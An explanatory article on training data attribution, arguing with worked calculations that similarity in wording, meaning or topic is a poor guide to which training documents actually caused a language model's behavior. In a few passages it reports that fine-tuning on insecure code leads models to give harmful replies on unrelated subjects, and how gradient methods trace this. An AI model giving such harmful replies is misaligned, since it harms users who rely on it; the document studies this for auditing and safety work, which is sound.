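# Why semantic similarity is a poor guide to which training data caused a model's behavior

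## What the claim says, and which kinds of similarity it concerns

Training data attribution is the study of which training examples are responsible for something a language model does. A large language model learns to produce text from existing text, and very little of its behavior comes from rules written by programmers. When a model gives out dangerous instructions, repeats a falsehood or takes on an unpleasant character, the training data are an obvious place to look for the reason. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), overseers could use attribution to study how harmful behaviors emerge, and developers could use it to curate safer training sets.

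The claim is that semantic similarity, or closeness in meaning, is an unreliable guide to which training documents caused a model's behavior. "Behavior" covers anything measurable about the model's outputs, such as the probability of one answer or the rate of harmful replies. A document can closely resemble a behavior without having contributed to it, and one with no obvious resemblance can have contributed a great deal. This matters because people who audit or filter training data usually search by subject. If a model can describe how to culture a pathogen, they look for the cause in documents about pathogens, and they delete those documents to keep the next model from doing the same. Such a search sometimes finds the cause, but nobody can count on that without a further check.

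### How a model learns from text

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of varied text, much of it from the web. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on up to hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and it produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is not specialized for any particular task. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples that developers pick for a purpose, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and a scoring procedure rewards the desirable ones and penalizes the rest. The scores may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is right.

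All of these stages adjust the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. Pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning adjust them to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the training text. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token before seeing it, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. A document's loss is the average over its tokens. The gradient of the loss has one entry for every weight, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone moved a little. A training step shifts all the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the loss.

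A document therefore affects the model only through its gradient, and its subject matters only insofar as it shapes that gradient. So whether documents about a subject cause behaviors about the same subject is an empirical question, and the answer could differ from one behavior to the next.

### Four things that pass for "similar"

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) sorts attribution methods by the information they use: shared words, embeddings, the model's internal states, or gradients. Comparing gradients is a way to estimate how training data affects the model, so gradient methods belong with methods that look for causes. The other three kinds measure similarity, and people who filter data also rely on topic labels.

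Lexical similarity is overlap in words. The usual score is BM25, a ranking formula from search engines. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, use a version that, for a query $q$ and a document $d$, amounts to

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N-n_w+0.5}{n_w+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f(w,d)}{f(w,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|d|/\bar D\right)}$$

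Here $f(w,d)$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs in the document, $|d|$ is the document's length, $\bar D$ is the average length in the collection, $N$ is the number of documents and $n_w$ is the number that contain $w$. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. The fraction approaches 1 as a word recurs, so a tenth occurrence adds much less than the first. The setting $k_1$ controls how fast the fraction rises, and $b$ controls how heavily the formula discounts long documents.

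To measure semantic similarity, an auditor passes both texts through an embedding model, which is generally not the model under audit. The embedding model turns each text into a vector (a list of perhaps a thousand numbers), so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Overlap in wording can distort the score, so it does not measure meaning alone, according to *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026).

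Topic labels are a cruder measure of similarity, but they take much less compute to apply once a classifier exists. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) had a large language model sort sample web pages into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats, such as tutorial or academic writing. They then trained a small classifier for each scheme to reproduce these labels and ran both over 200 billion tokens of web text. A topic filter uses such a classifier, or just a word list, to remove text on particular subjects. Wettig and colleagues also grouped the same pages by their embeddings alone and compared the groups with the topic and format labels. On a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (complete overlap), the groups scored 0.46 for topic and only 0.13 for format. An embedding search is therefore largely a search by topic, and it will tend to miss what a model learned from a text's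 form.

Similarity can also be measured with the audited model's own vectors. At every layer, the model computes a hidden state for each token, a vector that encodes the token and its context, and two texts count as similar if their hidden states are close together. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines training data attribution for the model Steerling-8B this way and says explicitly that the goal is similarity, not causation. The working system is a hybrid, because its search index stores about 11 billion chunks of text as embeddings from a different model, and a small trained network converts Steerling's internal vector into a form that can be looked up in that index.

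These measures can disagree over even a handful of sentences. Suppose an auditor wants to know why a model wrote "I cannot say which wild mushrooms are safe to eat", and the training data contain three documents of ten words each:

- A: "Wild horses are safe to approach when they eat hay."
- B: "Foragers must learn to tell edible fungi from poisonous lookalikes."
- C: "I cannot say which shares will rise in value tomorrow."

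BM25 ranks A first. With $k_1 = 1.2$ and the three documents as the whole collection, each word that the query shares with only one document adds 0.45 to that document's score, and "to", which occurs in two documents, adds 0.21. The parameter $b$ has no effect because the documents are equally long. Document A shares five words with the query and scores 2.00, C shares four and scores 1.78, and B shares only "to" and scores 0.21. In a corpus of realistic size, A's lead would be larger because "wild" and "safe" are rarer than "I" and "which".

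An embedding model would most likely rank B first, since it is the only document about telling edible mushrooms from dangerous ones. A topic classifier with a category for foraging would include B and exclude A and C, without ranking any of them. In the model's hidden states, C might well be closest to the query, because both contain a refusal to answer.

Only the BM25 scores here are calculated, and the other results are expectations. But document C has a real counterpart. When Schoenegger and Roth read the nearest neighbors of individual training examples, they often found safety refusals next to statements of the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its information ends. These texts differ in subject and meaning, and share only that the reply is not really about solving the user's task. The pattern appeared with hidden states and raw gradients. It also appeared with an embedding model, so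 the expected preference for B is uncertain too.

### The auditor's inference

Spelled out, the reasoning behind a search by subject runs as follows.

1. The behavior concerns subject S.
2. The training data that caused the behavior also concern S.
3. So a search of the training data for S will find the cause, and deleting what it finds will remove the behavior.

Auditors can usually tell whether premise 1 holds by reading the outputs. The step to 3 is difficult in practice, because a search for S will miss some documents and return others that did no harm, but better search tools can reduce these errors. Premise 2 is the one in dispute. If it is false, even a perfect search for S returns the wrong documents. Fine-tuning on insecure code, for example, casts doubt on premise 2 because it can lead a model to give harmful replies on subjects far from programming.

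In a less dramatic case, the premise held for one benchmark and failed for another. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes work on Olmo 3, whose developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes all of the model's training data. Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty took about 5.7 million training documents from 576 categories of topic and format and estimated how much each had influenced the model's answers on four benchmarks. The data that most influenced answers about everyday social situations included literature, writing about social life, customer support and question-and-answer threads, much as premise 2 would suggest. But the data behind answers to factual social science questions looked more like the data behind science and engineering knowledge, with its technical documentation and expository prose. An auditor who looked for "social" text would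 have been right about the questions on everyday situations but largely wrong about those on social science.

These are estimates of influence, but the two researchers also ran a more direct test. They made the model unlearn the most influential documents in the literature category, and its social reasoning score dropped further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. So even where the topic identified the right part of the corpus, it did not identify the most influential documents within it.

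### Why premise 2 appeals

The premise still has considerable support, because models do memorize text, and memorized text resembles its source by definition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a short biography of Celine Dion, in which fragments such as "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" appear word for word in the training corpus. Even without a theory of influence, these matches are reason to suspect that the pages containing them influenced the biography.

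Some evidence extends the point beyond copying. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) compares the gradients of web texts with those of versions that keep the meaning but change the wording, such as translations. The two gradients are more alike in more capable models, so training such a model on a text or on its translation pushes the weights in similar directions. Because documents affect a model through their gradients, this supports premise 2, and it is probably the best argument available for text that the model has not memorized. However, it applies only to documents that mean the same thing. Documents about the same subject can have very different meanings, as with a manual for making a poison and a history of its prohibition.

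Similarity is also convenient to check. Anyone can read a document and an output and see whether they match, but no one can see the effect of a gradient by reading. Text matching also works on entire corpora. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches the full training data of the model OLMo 2 32B, 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds per response. The tool is fast because it uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that begins there, so it can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

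OLMoTrace first finds the longest stretches of the response that occur verbatim in the training data, excluding any that run past the end of a sentence. It keeps the long and unusual ones, about one for every twenty tokens of the response, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by BM25, using the user's prompt and the response together as the query.

Liu and colleagues say they chose word overlap because influence functions, which estimate a document's effect from gradients without retraining the model, are intractable on trillions of tokens. They instead retrieve matching text, on the working assumption that documents which share wording with a response probably helped to produce it. This is premise 2 applied to wording, and they did not test it. Their evaluation graded the retrieved documents for relevance, with a human expert giving the top document an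 average of 1.90 out of 3, and they warn against reading a match as a cause. Results from Anders and colleagues support this warning. For a smaller OLMo 2 model, they found that only 11% of the top hundred documents by BM25 were also in the top hundred by estimated influence.

Exact matching can also miss a true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test on code whose variables and functions had been renamed. Each new name interrupts the matching text, and on passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how highly they ranked the true source.

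The programmer Simon Willison makes a different complaint in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (2025). He asked Olmo 3 for his own conference biography, got one with invented jobs in it, and found that the documents OLMoTrace highlighted had nothing to do with him. One of them, about another man, contained the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in". That document is useless as a source of facts about Willison, but it could still have contributed to the response, because a model has to learn from somewhere how conference biographies are written, and other people's biographies are a likely place. Rejecting the document because it is about the wrong person assumes premise 2.

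## What it means for training data to cause a behavior

Whether that other man's biography helped Olmo 3 write Willison's depends on what the model would have written if the page had been missing from its training data. Finding out requires training a second model without the page. Madsen and colleagues, whose system retrieves similar text, acknowledge that they would have to approximate the results of retraining to claim influence.

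A survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), traces this comparison to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who in 1982 described how to refit a model without one case and see how much the result changes. The comparison also fits a well-known view in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) quotes David Lewis: "We think of a cause as something that makes a difference". Lewis measured that difference from what would have happened without the cause.

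### The retraining comparison

Let $D$ be the training data, $S$ some part of it, and $m$ a number that measures the behavior. Training on $D$ with random seed $r$ produces the weights $\theta_r(D)$. The causal influence of $S$ on the behavior is

$$I(S)=\mathbb{E}_r\big[m(\theta_r(D))\big]-\mathbb{E}_r\big[m(\theta_r(D\setminus S))\big]$$

where $D\setminus S$ is the training data without $S$, and $\mathbb{E}_r$ is the average over seeds. If 5% of replies are harmful after training on everything and 2% after training without $S$, the influence of $S$ is 3 percentage points. A negative value means that $S$ held the behavior down.

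Papers define influence differently. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) subtracts in the opposite order, which reverses the sign. Anders and colleagues define influence as the size of the change without its sign, so a document that promotes a behavior and one that suppresses it can get the same score.

The random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data can produce different models. This is why an example's effect is averaged over training runs. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) found that this noise is often larger than the effect of a single example. In rare cases, an example did have a consistent effect on a given prediction, and the researchers advise trusting attributions only in those cases.

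Removing a training point can also change how much a model's predictions vary between training runs, which the average prediction doesn't show. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, fitted small networks to a one-dimensional data set and looked for the most influential point. Deleting one point moved the average prediction the most, but deleting another, which moved the average only modestly, made the predictions vary far more from run to run. A developer who trains once and releases the result would care about this variation, because it makes a bad outcome more likely even if the average stays the same.

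Strictly, the definition describes a training procedure. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) explicitly studies the whole distribution of models that a procedure can produce. An auditor usually has one particular model to explain, and the average over other runs is only a guide to it. *MAGIC* (2025) addresses this narrower problem, which it calls "single-model" data attribution.

Either way, measuring the influence of each of $n$ documents takes $n+1$ training runs, which for OLMo 2 32B would mean more than three billion. For large models, researchers therefore estimate influence, or they retrain a few times without some large group of documents.

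### Three data points, refitted exactly

A least-squares fit is small enough to retrain by hand, and it involves no randomness. Take the model $y = a x_1 + b x_2$, which has two weights, and train it on three points:

- A: $x=(1,0)$, $y=3$
- B: $x=(1,1)$, $y=2$
- C: $x=(0,1)$, $y=2$

Least squares picks the weights that minimize $(a-3)^2+(a+b-2)^2+(b-2)^2$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $2a+b=5$ and $a+2b=4$, so $a=2$ and $b=1$. Let the behavior be the prediction at the query $(1,0)$, which equals $a$ and is therefore 2. Refitting without each point in turn gives these results:

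| Point removed | Cosine with the query | Prediction after refitting | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| B | 0.71 | 3 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | −1 |

Cosine similarity correctly ranks A as the point that matters most, but it is wrong about B and C. A similarity search would treat B as fairly relevant and C as unrelated, because C is at right angles to the query. Yet removing either B or C raises the prediction by exactly 1.

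C has this effect because of B. C pulls $b$ upward, and since B holds the sum $a+b$ near 2, a larger $b$ means a smaller $a$. If the data contained only A and C, removing C would leave the prediction at 3. The influence of a training example therefore depends on the rest of the training set, whereas the cosine between two vectors does not. This three-point example shows only that the two measures can give different results. How often they do so in language models has to be tested empirically.

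### Removing, adding and rewriting

Removal is the standard intervention, but people also add to training data and rewrite it, and the effects can differ greatly. In the example, removing A lowers the prediction by 2. Adding a second copy of A raises it by only 0.4, because the first copy already brings the prediction most of the way to A's value. Changing A's value from 3 to −3 lowers the prediction to −2, twice the drop caused by removal.

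Ilyas and colleagues found a similar gap in image classifiers. They trained hundreds of thousands of small networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labeled pictures, and learned to predict each network's output from which images its subset contained. They used this predictor to choose the training images whose removal would most hurt a particular test prediction. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images, or 0.4% of the total, made the classifier wrong. When they mislabeled the chosen images instead of removing them, 35 were enough.

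Rewriting can also isolate one property of a text. Suppose someone suspects that the security flaws in a set of programs cause a model's harmful replies. Deleting the programs would remove the flaws, but also the code and the format of the examples. Retraining on corrected versions would change little except the flaws.

If a training run has a fixed length, removing text also requires choosing what to replace it with, either new documents or more passes over the remaining ones. The measured influence of the removed text then includes the effect of the replacement.

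### The finished model and the original run

Outsiders can rarely repeat a training run. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between investigators who have the training algorithm, some saved intermediate versions of the model, or only the finished model. An investigator with the algorithm can ask how much a document contributed. The paper argues that someone with only the finished model has to ask instead how sensitive that model is to the document now.

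One proposed way to measure this sensitivity is to train the finished model a little further, once on all the data and once on all the data except the document, and compare the results over many random orderings of the data. The run on all the data is necessary because most networks stop training before they converge, so further training would change the model even with the document included.

The three-point fit shows how the two questions can have different answers. If we start from the finished weights, $a=2$ and $b=1$, and take one gradient step of size 0.1 on half the squared error, the prediction becomes 1.9 without A and 2.1 without B. Without C it stays at exactly 2, because the first step changes only $b$. After many more steps, the three predictions reach 0, 3 and 3, as in the refit.

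They must get there because this fit has a single best solution. A large network has no such guarantee, and it may retain what it learned from a document long after the document is removed. So a document that was essential to the original run can look unimportant in a test on the finished model. The unlearning experiment on Olmo 3's social reasoning was also a test on the finished model, so it does not directly show what would have happened if Ai2 had never trained on those documents.

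### When many documents teach the same thing

Now put a second copy of A into the training data. The prediction is 2.4. Removing one copy brings it back to 2.0, and removing both brings it to 0. More generally, with $k$ copies of A the prediction is $6k/(2k+1)$, and removing one copy lowers it by $6/(4k^2-1)$:

| Copies of A | Prediction | Effect of removing one | Sum of the single effects | Effect of removing all |
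|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 2.857 | 0.015 | 0.15 | 2.857 |
| 1,000 | 2.9985 | 0.0000015 | 0.0015 | 2.9985 |

With a thousand copies, each copy has negligible influence on its own, but together they account for the entire prediction. This is called overdetermination, which means that several causes are present and fewer would have been enough. Koh and colleagues describe the same possibility for real data, where removing one point from a cluster may hardly change a model even though removing the whole cluster would change it. When thousands of web pages contain the same fact or show the same habit, each page should likewise have almost no influence alone, because a language model would have learned it from the others.

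Adding up the influences of a group's members therefore doesn't give the influence of the group. In the table, summing the effects of single removals gives far too little. Summing the effects of single additions gives too much. Starting from B and C alone, each copy of A would add 2 on its own, but both together add only 2.4. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of scoring examples separately and selecting the highest-scoring ones, because it ignores interactions and over-counts near-duplicates.

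Redundancy also makes estimates harder. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one popular method's success at finding the documents that taught an invented fact fell from about 90% to below 10% as the number of differently worded documents rose from 1 to 50. The paper attributes this drop to a weakness of the methods, which average over whole documents when the evidence is in a few tokens. But even a perfect estimate of the effect of removing a single document would have been a poor way to find them, since removing one document out of fifty probably changes very little.

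A group of documents is necessary for a behavior, given a particular training set and procedure, if a model trained without the group lacks the behavior. A group is sufficient, given some background data, if adding it to that data produces the behavior. Here the behavior counts as present when the prediction is at least 1, and the background data are B and C. When A occurs twice, each copy is sufficient and neither is necessary, but the pair is necessary.

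The group of training examples necessary for a prediction can be small. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) searched for sets of examples whose removal would flip a classifier's prediction and often found small ones, including for high-confidence predictions. High confidence therefore doesn't show that a prediction depends on many training examples.

The difference between necessary and sufficient matters to someone who wants to eliminate a behavior. Finding a sufficient document may explain how the model could have acquired the behavior, but deleting it won't eliminate the behavior if another sufficient document remains. In the example with a thousand copies, a filter that caught 999 of them would lower the prediction only from about 3 to 2. A language model learns much less from one document than this two-weight model learns from one point, so a real filter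 should do better at the same catch rate. It will still fail if the remaining documents are enough to produce the behavior.

### Does "the cause" have a definite meaning?

Overdetermination raises an objection to the whole definition, because if a thousand documents taught the model something and none of them has any influence, the behavior seems to have no cause. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) argues that leaving out one example at a time cannot be a gold standard, and considers a test example that is an exact copy of a training example. Removing the training copy may barely move the classifier's decision boundary, even though one might expect that copy to be the most influential example. The paper also concedes that this expectation makes sense only if the model memorizes its training examples. Without memorization, the expectation is a form of premise 2, and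 a small measured influence may be correct.

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) illustrates the problem with an election. When a candidate wins 11 to 0, no single vote is a cause on the simple test, because changing it would not have altered the result, whereas at 6 to 5 each winning vote passes the test. To handle such cases, the paper defines a degree of responsibility, $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the vote decisive. At 11 to 0, five other votes would have to switch first, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

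Data Shapley, a method for valuing training data, instead adds the examples in random order, credits each with the change it makes when added, and averages over the orders. With B and C already in place, the first copy of A adds 2 and the second adds 0.4, so each copy gets 1.2 and the shares sum to the correct total of 2.4. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) analyzes an idealized setting where a model needs only one example of each kind. It proves that with $m \ge 2$ examples of a kind, removing any one of them has an effect of exactly zero, while Data Shapley gives each a share of $1/m$.

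Such shares may be a fair basis for paying the people who supplied the data, but they do not predict the effect of deleting a document. Deleting a copy of A with a share of 1.2 lowers the prediction by only 0.4.

The phrase "the cause of the behavior" is incomplete until someone names the group of documents and the intervention. Philosophers who hold a contrastive view of causation say something similar about causes in general. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. Stealing the cake rather than leaving the shop without it caused her illness, but stealing it rather than buying it did not.

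We can make Willison's complaint about Olmo 3 precise in the same way. Deleting the one page about another entrepreneur would probably not change how the model writes conference biographies, but deleting every such biography might change it considerably. Rewriting all the biographies to leave out past jobs would test whether the model learned from them to invent past jobs. These are three different questions, and retraining would give each a definite answer, even if the effect were small or uncertain.

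The definition lets the auditor choose the group of documents, and auditors will often choose by subject. If the behavior survives retraining without documents on that subject, those documents were not necessary for it. They may still have been sufficient, since the behavior could have survived because documents on other subjects can also produce it.

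## Why influence departs from similarity

Retraining without a document measures its influence but does not explain why some documents matter and others do not. Explaining this requires a formula that connects a document to a behavior. Influence functions provide one, using gradients and the curvature of the loss. Koh and Liang (2017) brought the method from statistics into deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) first applied it to large language models, with up to 52 billion weights, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

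### Deriving the formula

Instead of deleting a training example $z$ outright, give its loss a small extra weight $\epsilon$. Training now looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimize

$$\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)$$

Setting $\epsilon=0$ gives ordinary training, while $\epsilon=-1$ removes the example, because the extra term cancels the example's own term in the sum.

At the minimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero. A small change in $\epsilon$ adds a gradient of $\epsilon\nabla L(z)$, and the weights must shift until the other terms cancel it. If they shift by $\Delta\theta$, the gradient of the training loss changes by about $H\Delta\theta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. Setting $H\Delta\theta+\epsilon\nabla L(z)=0$ gives

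$$\Delta\theta\approx-\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

The behavior $m$ then changes by $\nabla m\cdot\Delta\theta$. Putting $\epsilon=-1$, and subtracting the result without $z$ from the result with it, as in the definition of causal influence, we get

$$I(z)\approx-\nabla m^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

Often the behavior is the log probability of some text $q$, such as a model's reply. That is minus the loss on $q$, so the signs cancel:

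$$I(z)\approx\nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The influence estimate is the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient. The training gradient is the direction in which the training example pushes the weights, and the query gradient is the direction in which moving them would make the reply more likely.

The Hessian describes how sharply the training loss rises when the weights move in each direction. If many examples depend on a direction, the loss rises steeply along it, so removing one example hardly moves the weights. If few do, removing an example with an equally large gradient moves them much further. Koh and Liang call this effect the "resistance" of the other training points. The Hessian also captures how changing one weight can change the best value for another.

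The derivation assumes that training has reached a single best solution, which is rarely true of large networks, so $H$ may have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues replace $H$ with an approximation that is always invertible. They note that the result describes small changes around the final weights, which makes it a better guide to the finished model than to the original training run.

### The three points again

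The least-squares fit from the previous section meets the assumptions exactly. Taking half the squared error as the loss, a point's gradient is $-r_i x_i$, where the residual $r_i$ is its true value minus the model's prediction. The behavior is the prediction at the query $x_q=(1,0)$, and its gradient is simply $x_q$. The formula becomes

$$I(z_i)\approx r_i\;x_q^\top H^{-1}x_i,\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

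| Point | $x_q\cdot x_i$ | $x_q^\top H^{-1}x_i$ | Residual | Estimated influence | Influence from refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | +2/3 | +2 |
| B | 1 | 1/3 | −1 | −1/3 | −1 |
| C | 0 | −1/3 | 1 | −1/3 | −1 |

The estimates have the right signs and the right order, but they are too small by a factor of 3. The formula assumes that the curvature stays the same when a point is removed, but removing one of only three points changes it a lot. In least squares, the exact effect is the estimate divided by $1-x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$, and this divisor is 1/3 for every point here. The error shrinks as the data set grows. With ten copies of A, the estimate for removing one copy is only about 10% too small.

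The table also shows where similarity differs from influence. The plain inner product in the first column is the same for A and B and zero for C. The inverse Hessian makes C's influence nonzero, and the residual makes B's negative.

### What a gradient match consists of

Language models have no residuals in this sense, but their gradients contain something very similar. Most of a model's weights are in linear layers. For each token, such a layer receives an activation vector $a$, which encodes the token and the text before it, and multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$ to produce $s=Wa$. Training then computes an error signal $\delta$, the rate at which the loss changes with each entry of $s$.

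The weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies $a_j$ and adds the result to $s_i$, so its entry in the gradient is $\delta_i a_j$. The gradient for one token is therefore the outer product $\delta a^\top$, a table of every error entry multiplied by every activation. To compare it with the gradient for a token in another text, multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up:

$$\sum_{i,j}(\delta_i a_j)(\delta'_i a'_j)=(a\cdot a')\,(\delta\cdot\delta')$$

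The gradient match between two tokens is their activation similarity times their error-signal similarity, and the same holds for cosines. If two tokens have an activation cosine of 0.9 but an error cosine of only 0.1, their gradients have a cosine of 0.09. Another pair with an activation cosine of 0.5 and an error cosine of 0.8 has a gradient cosine of 0.40, although its activations are less alike.

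For whole documents, these products add up over all pairs of tokens and all layers. Curvature complicates the sum, but K-FAC, a common approximation to the Hessian, keeps the product form and only rescales each of the two similarities. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) uses this factorization to save space. For each layer, it compresses a document's gradient to two vectors of 32 numbers, one for activations and one for errors. It then compares two documents by multiplying the similarity of their activation vectors by the similarity of their error vectors.

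Semantic similarity corresponds most closely to the activation factor. A search through a model's hidden states, the kind of attribution that Madsen and colleagues define, compares something like $a$ with $a'$ and leaves out the error signals. But the error signal determines how the model should change. In the final layer, it is the vector of the model's next-token probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the token that actually came next. So it depends on which token came next and how well the model predicted it.

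This may explain an odd result about word order. Grosse and colleagues made up a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and estimated how much training on various sentences would help a model complete it with the name. Reworded sentences stayed influential as long as the name came after the office. When the name came first, influence dropped sharply, and deleting the office from the reversed sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

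BM25 ignores word order, and an embedding model would probably also treat the original and reversed sentences as nearly identical. But the original trains the model to predict a name from an office, while the reversed sentence trains it to predict an office from a name, so there is little reason to expect their gradients to match. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the two sentences update different layers. They add that in real training, learning the fact in one order might still help the model produce it in the other, in ways that influence functions do not capture.

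### Similar text with little effect, or the opposite one

A closely matching document can have almost no influence when the model already predicts it well. Yu and colleagues prove that the gradient of a token's loss equals $1-p$ times the gradient of another loss, the negative log-odds $-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. In the final layer, the error signal of the log-odds loss has a length between 1 and about 1.41, so the error signal of the token's ordinary loss shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 1.

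Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.999 after "The capital of France is". A page with that sentence gets a factor of one minus that probability, or 0.001, at the token "Paris". If the model had given the token a probability of 0.2, the factor would be 0.8. The residual is the corresponding factor in the three-point fit, and it explains why each of a thousand copies of A has so little influence.

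However, the page may be one of the reasons the finished model gives "Paris" such a high probability, even though the page's gradient in that model is small. When Yu and colleagues used log-odds gradients instead, the top-ranked documents proved more important in a retraining test. So the factor $1-p$ is partly a real reason influence departs from similarity and partly an error that comes from estimating influence at the end of training.

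A matching document can also push the wrong way. A positive match between gradients means that a training step on the document will lower the query's loss, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, and a negative match means it will raise it. Suppose that after "This mushroom is", a model gives "safe" a probability of 0.5, "poisonous" 0.4 and some other word 0.1. The behavior to explain is the answer "safe", whose error signal in the final layer is $(-0.5,\,0.4,\,0.1)$. We can compare three training sentences, taking all activation vectors to have length 1:

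- "This mushroom is safe" has the same error signal, so the match is 0.42.
- "This mushroom is poisonous" has the error signal $(0.5,\,-0.6,\,0.1)$, so the match is −0.48.
- "This bridge is safe" has different activations. If their cosine with the query's is 0.3 and the model gives the same probabilities, the match is about 0.13.

A search for text about mushrooms would return both mushroom sentences and probably miss the one about the bridge. But the sentence about the bridge promotes the behavior, and the one about poisonous mushrooms suppresses it. An auditor who deleted everything about mushrooms to stop a model from calling them safe would also delete the warnings. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) states the general rule that removing an example with a negative score should make the model more confident in its prediction.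 A real network has many layers, and the sentence about poisonous mushrooms would also teach it things that both answers share, so the overall sign of that sentence's influence is harder to predict than in this calculation.

### Dissimilar text with a real effect

Point C affects the query even though the two vectors are at right angles. Similarly, suppose a model that predicts hotel ratings was trained on glowing reviews of hotels that are both quiet and central. These reviews don't show which quality led to the praise. High ratings for central but noisy hotels suggest that it was location, so they lower the prediction for a quiet hotel far from the center. They do this without mentioning quiet hotels, because the model must still fit the reviews of hotels with both qualities, and giving more weight to location leaves less for quiet.

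Koh and Liang found a similar effect in a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without the inverse Hessian in the influence formula, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognize a given 7. The full formula showed that many of those images made the model worse at recognizing it.

However, correcting for curvature can also make the top-ranked text look more similar to the query. On a language model with 810 million weights, Grosse and colleagues compared their influence estimates with plain gradient matches, which leave out the Hessian. The top sequences in the plain ranking had no noticeable relation to the query, while those in the full ranking clearly shared tokens with it. The full estimates were also more accurate by the researchers' own test.

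Texts on different subjects can also train the same skill or manner. One query in the same study was a word problem about a girl who sells hair clips to her friends. In the smallest model, an influential passage came from a lawsuit about the clips that secured an elevator. In the model with 52 billion weights, one of the most influential passages explained the "friendship paradox" by adding up how many friends several girls have. It shared step-by-step arithmetic with the query but had nothing to do with clips or sales. When the query was a binary search in Python with meaningless variable names, a Java version of the algorithm ranked near the top. For a joke reply that made Justin Bieber prime minister of Canada, the 50 most influential sequences included political satire from Britain and the United States.

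The elevator lawsuit is the sort of result word matching would return, and a thoughtful reader might look for passages like the others, but a search by subject wouldn't rank any of them first. But readers can't generally count on recognizing the connection between training data and behavior. Reddy and colleagues studied models that give harmful replies on many subjects after fine-tuning on insecure code. Earlier fine-tuning experiments had established that the insecure code causes such replies and that closely matched secure code does not. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of the harmful replies with those of 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 secure ones that closely resembled them. A randomly chosen insecure program matched the replies better than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model. Chance would be 50% in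 both. The gradients therefore show some trace of a real effect, though it is faint in Qwen.

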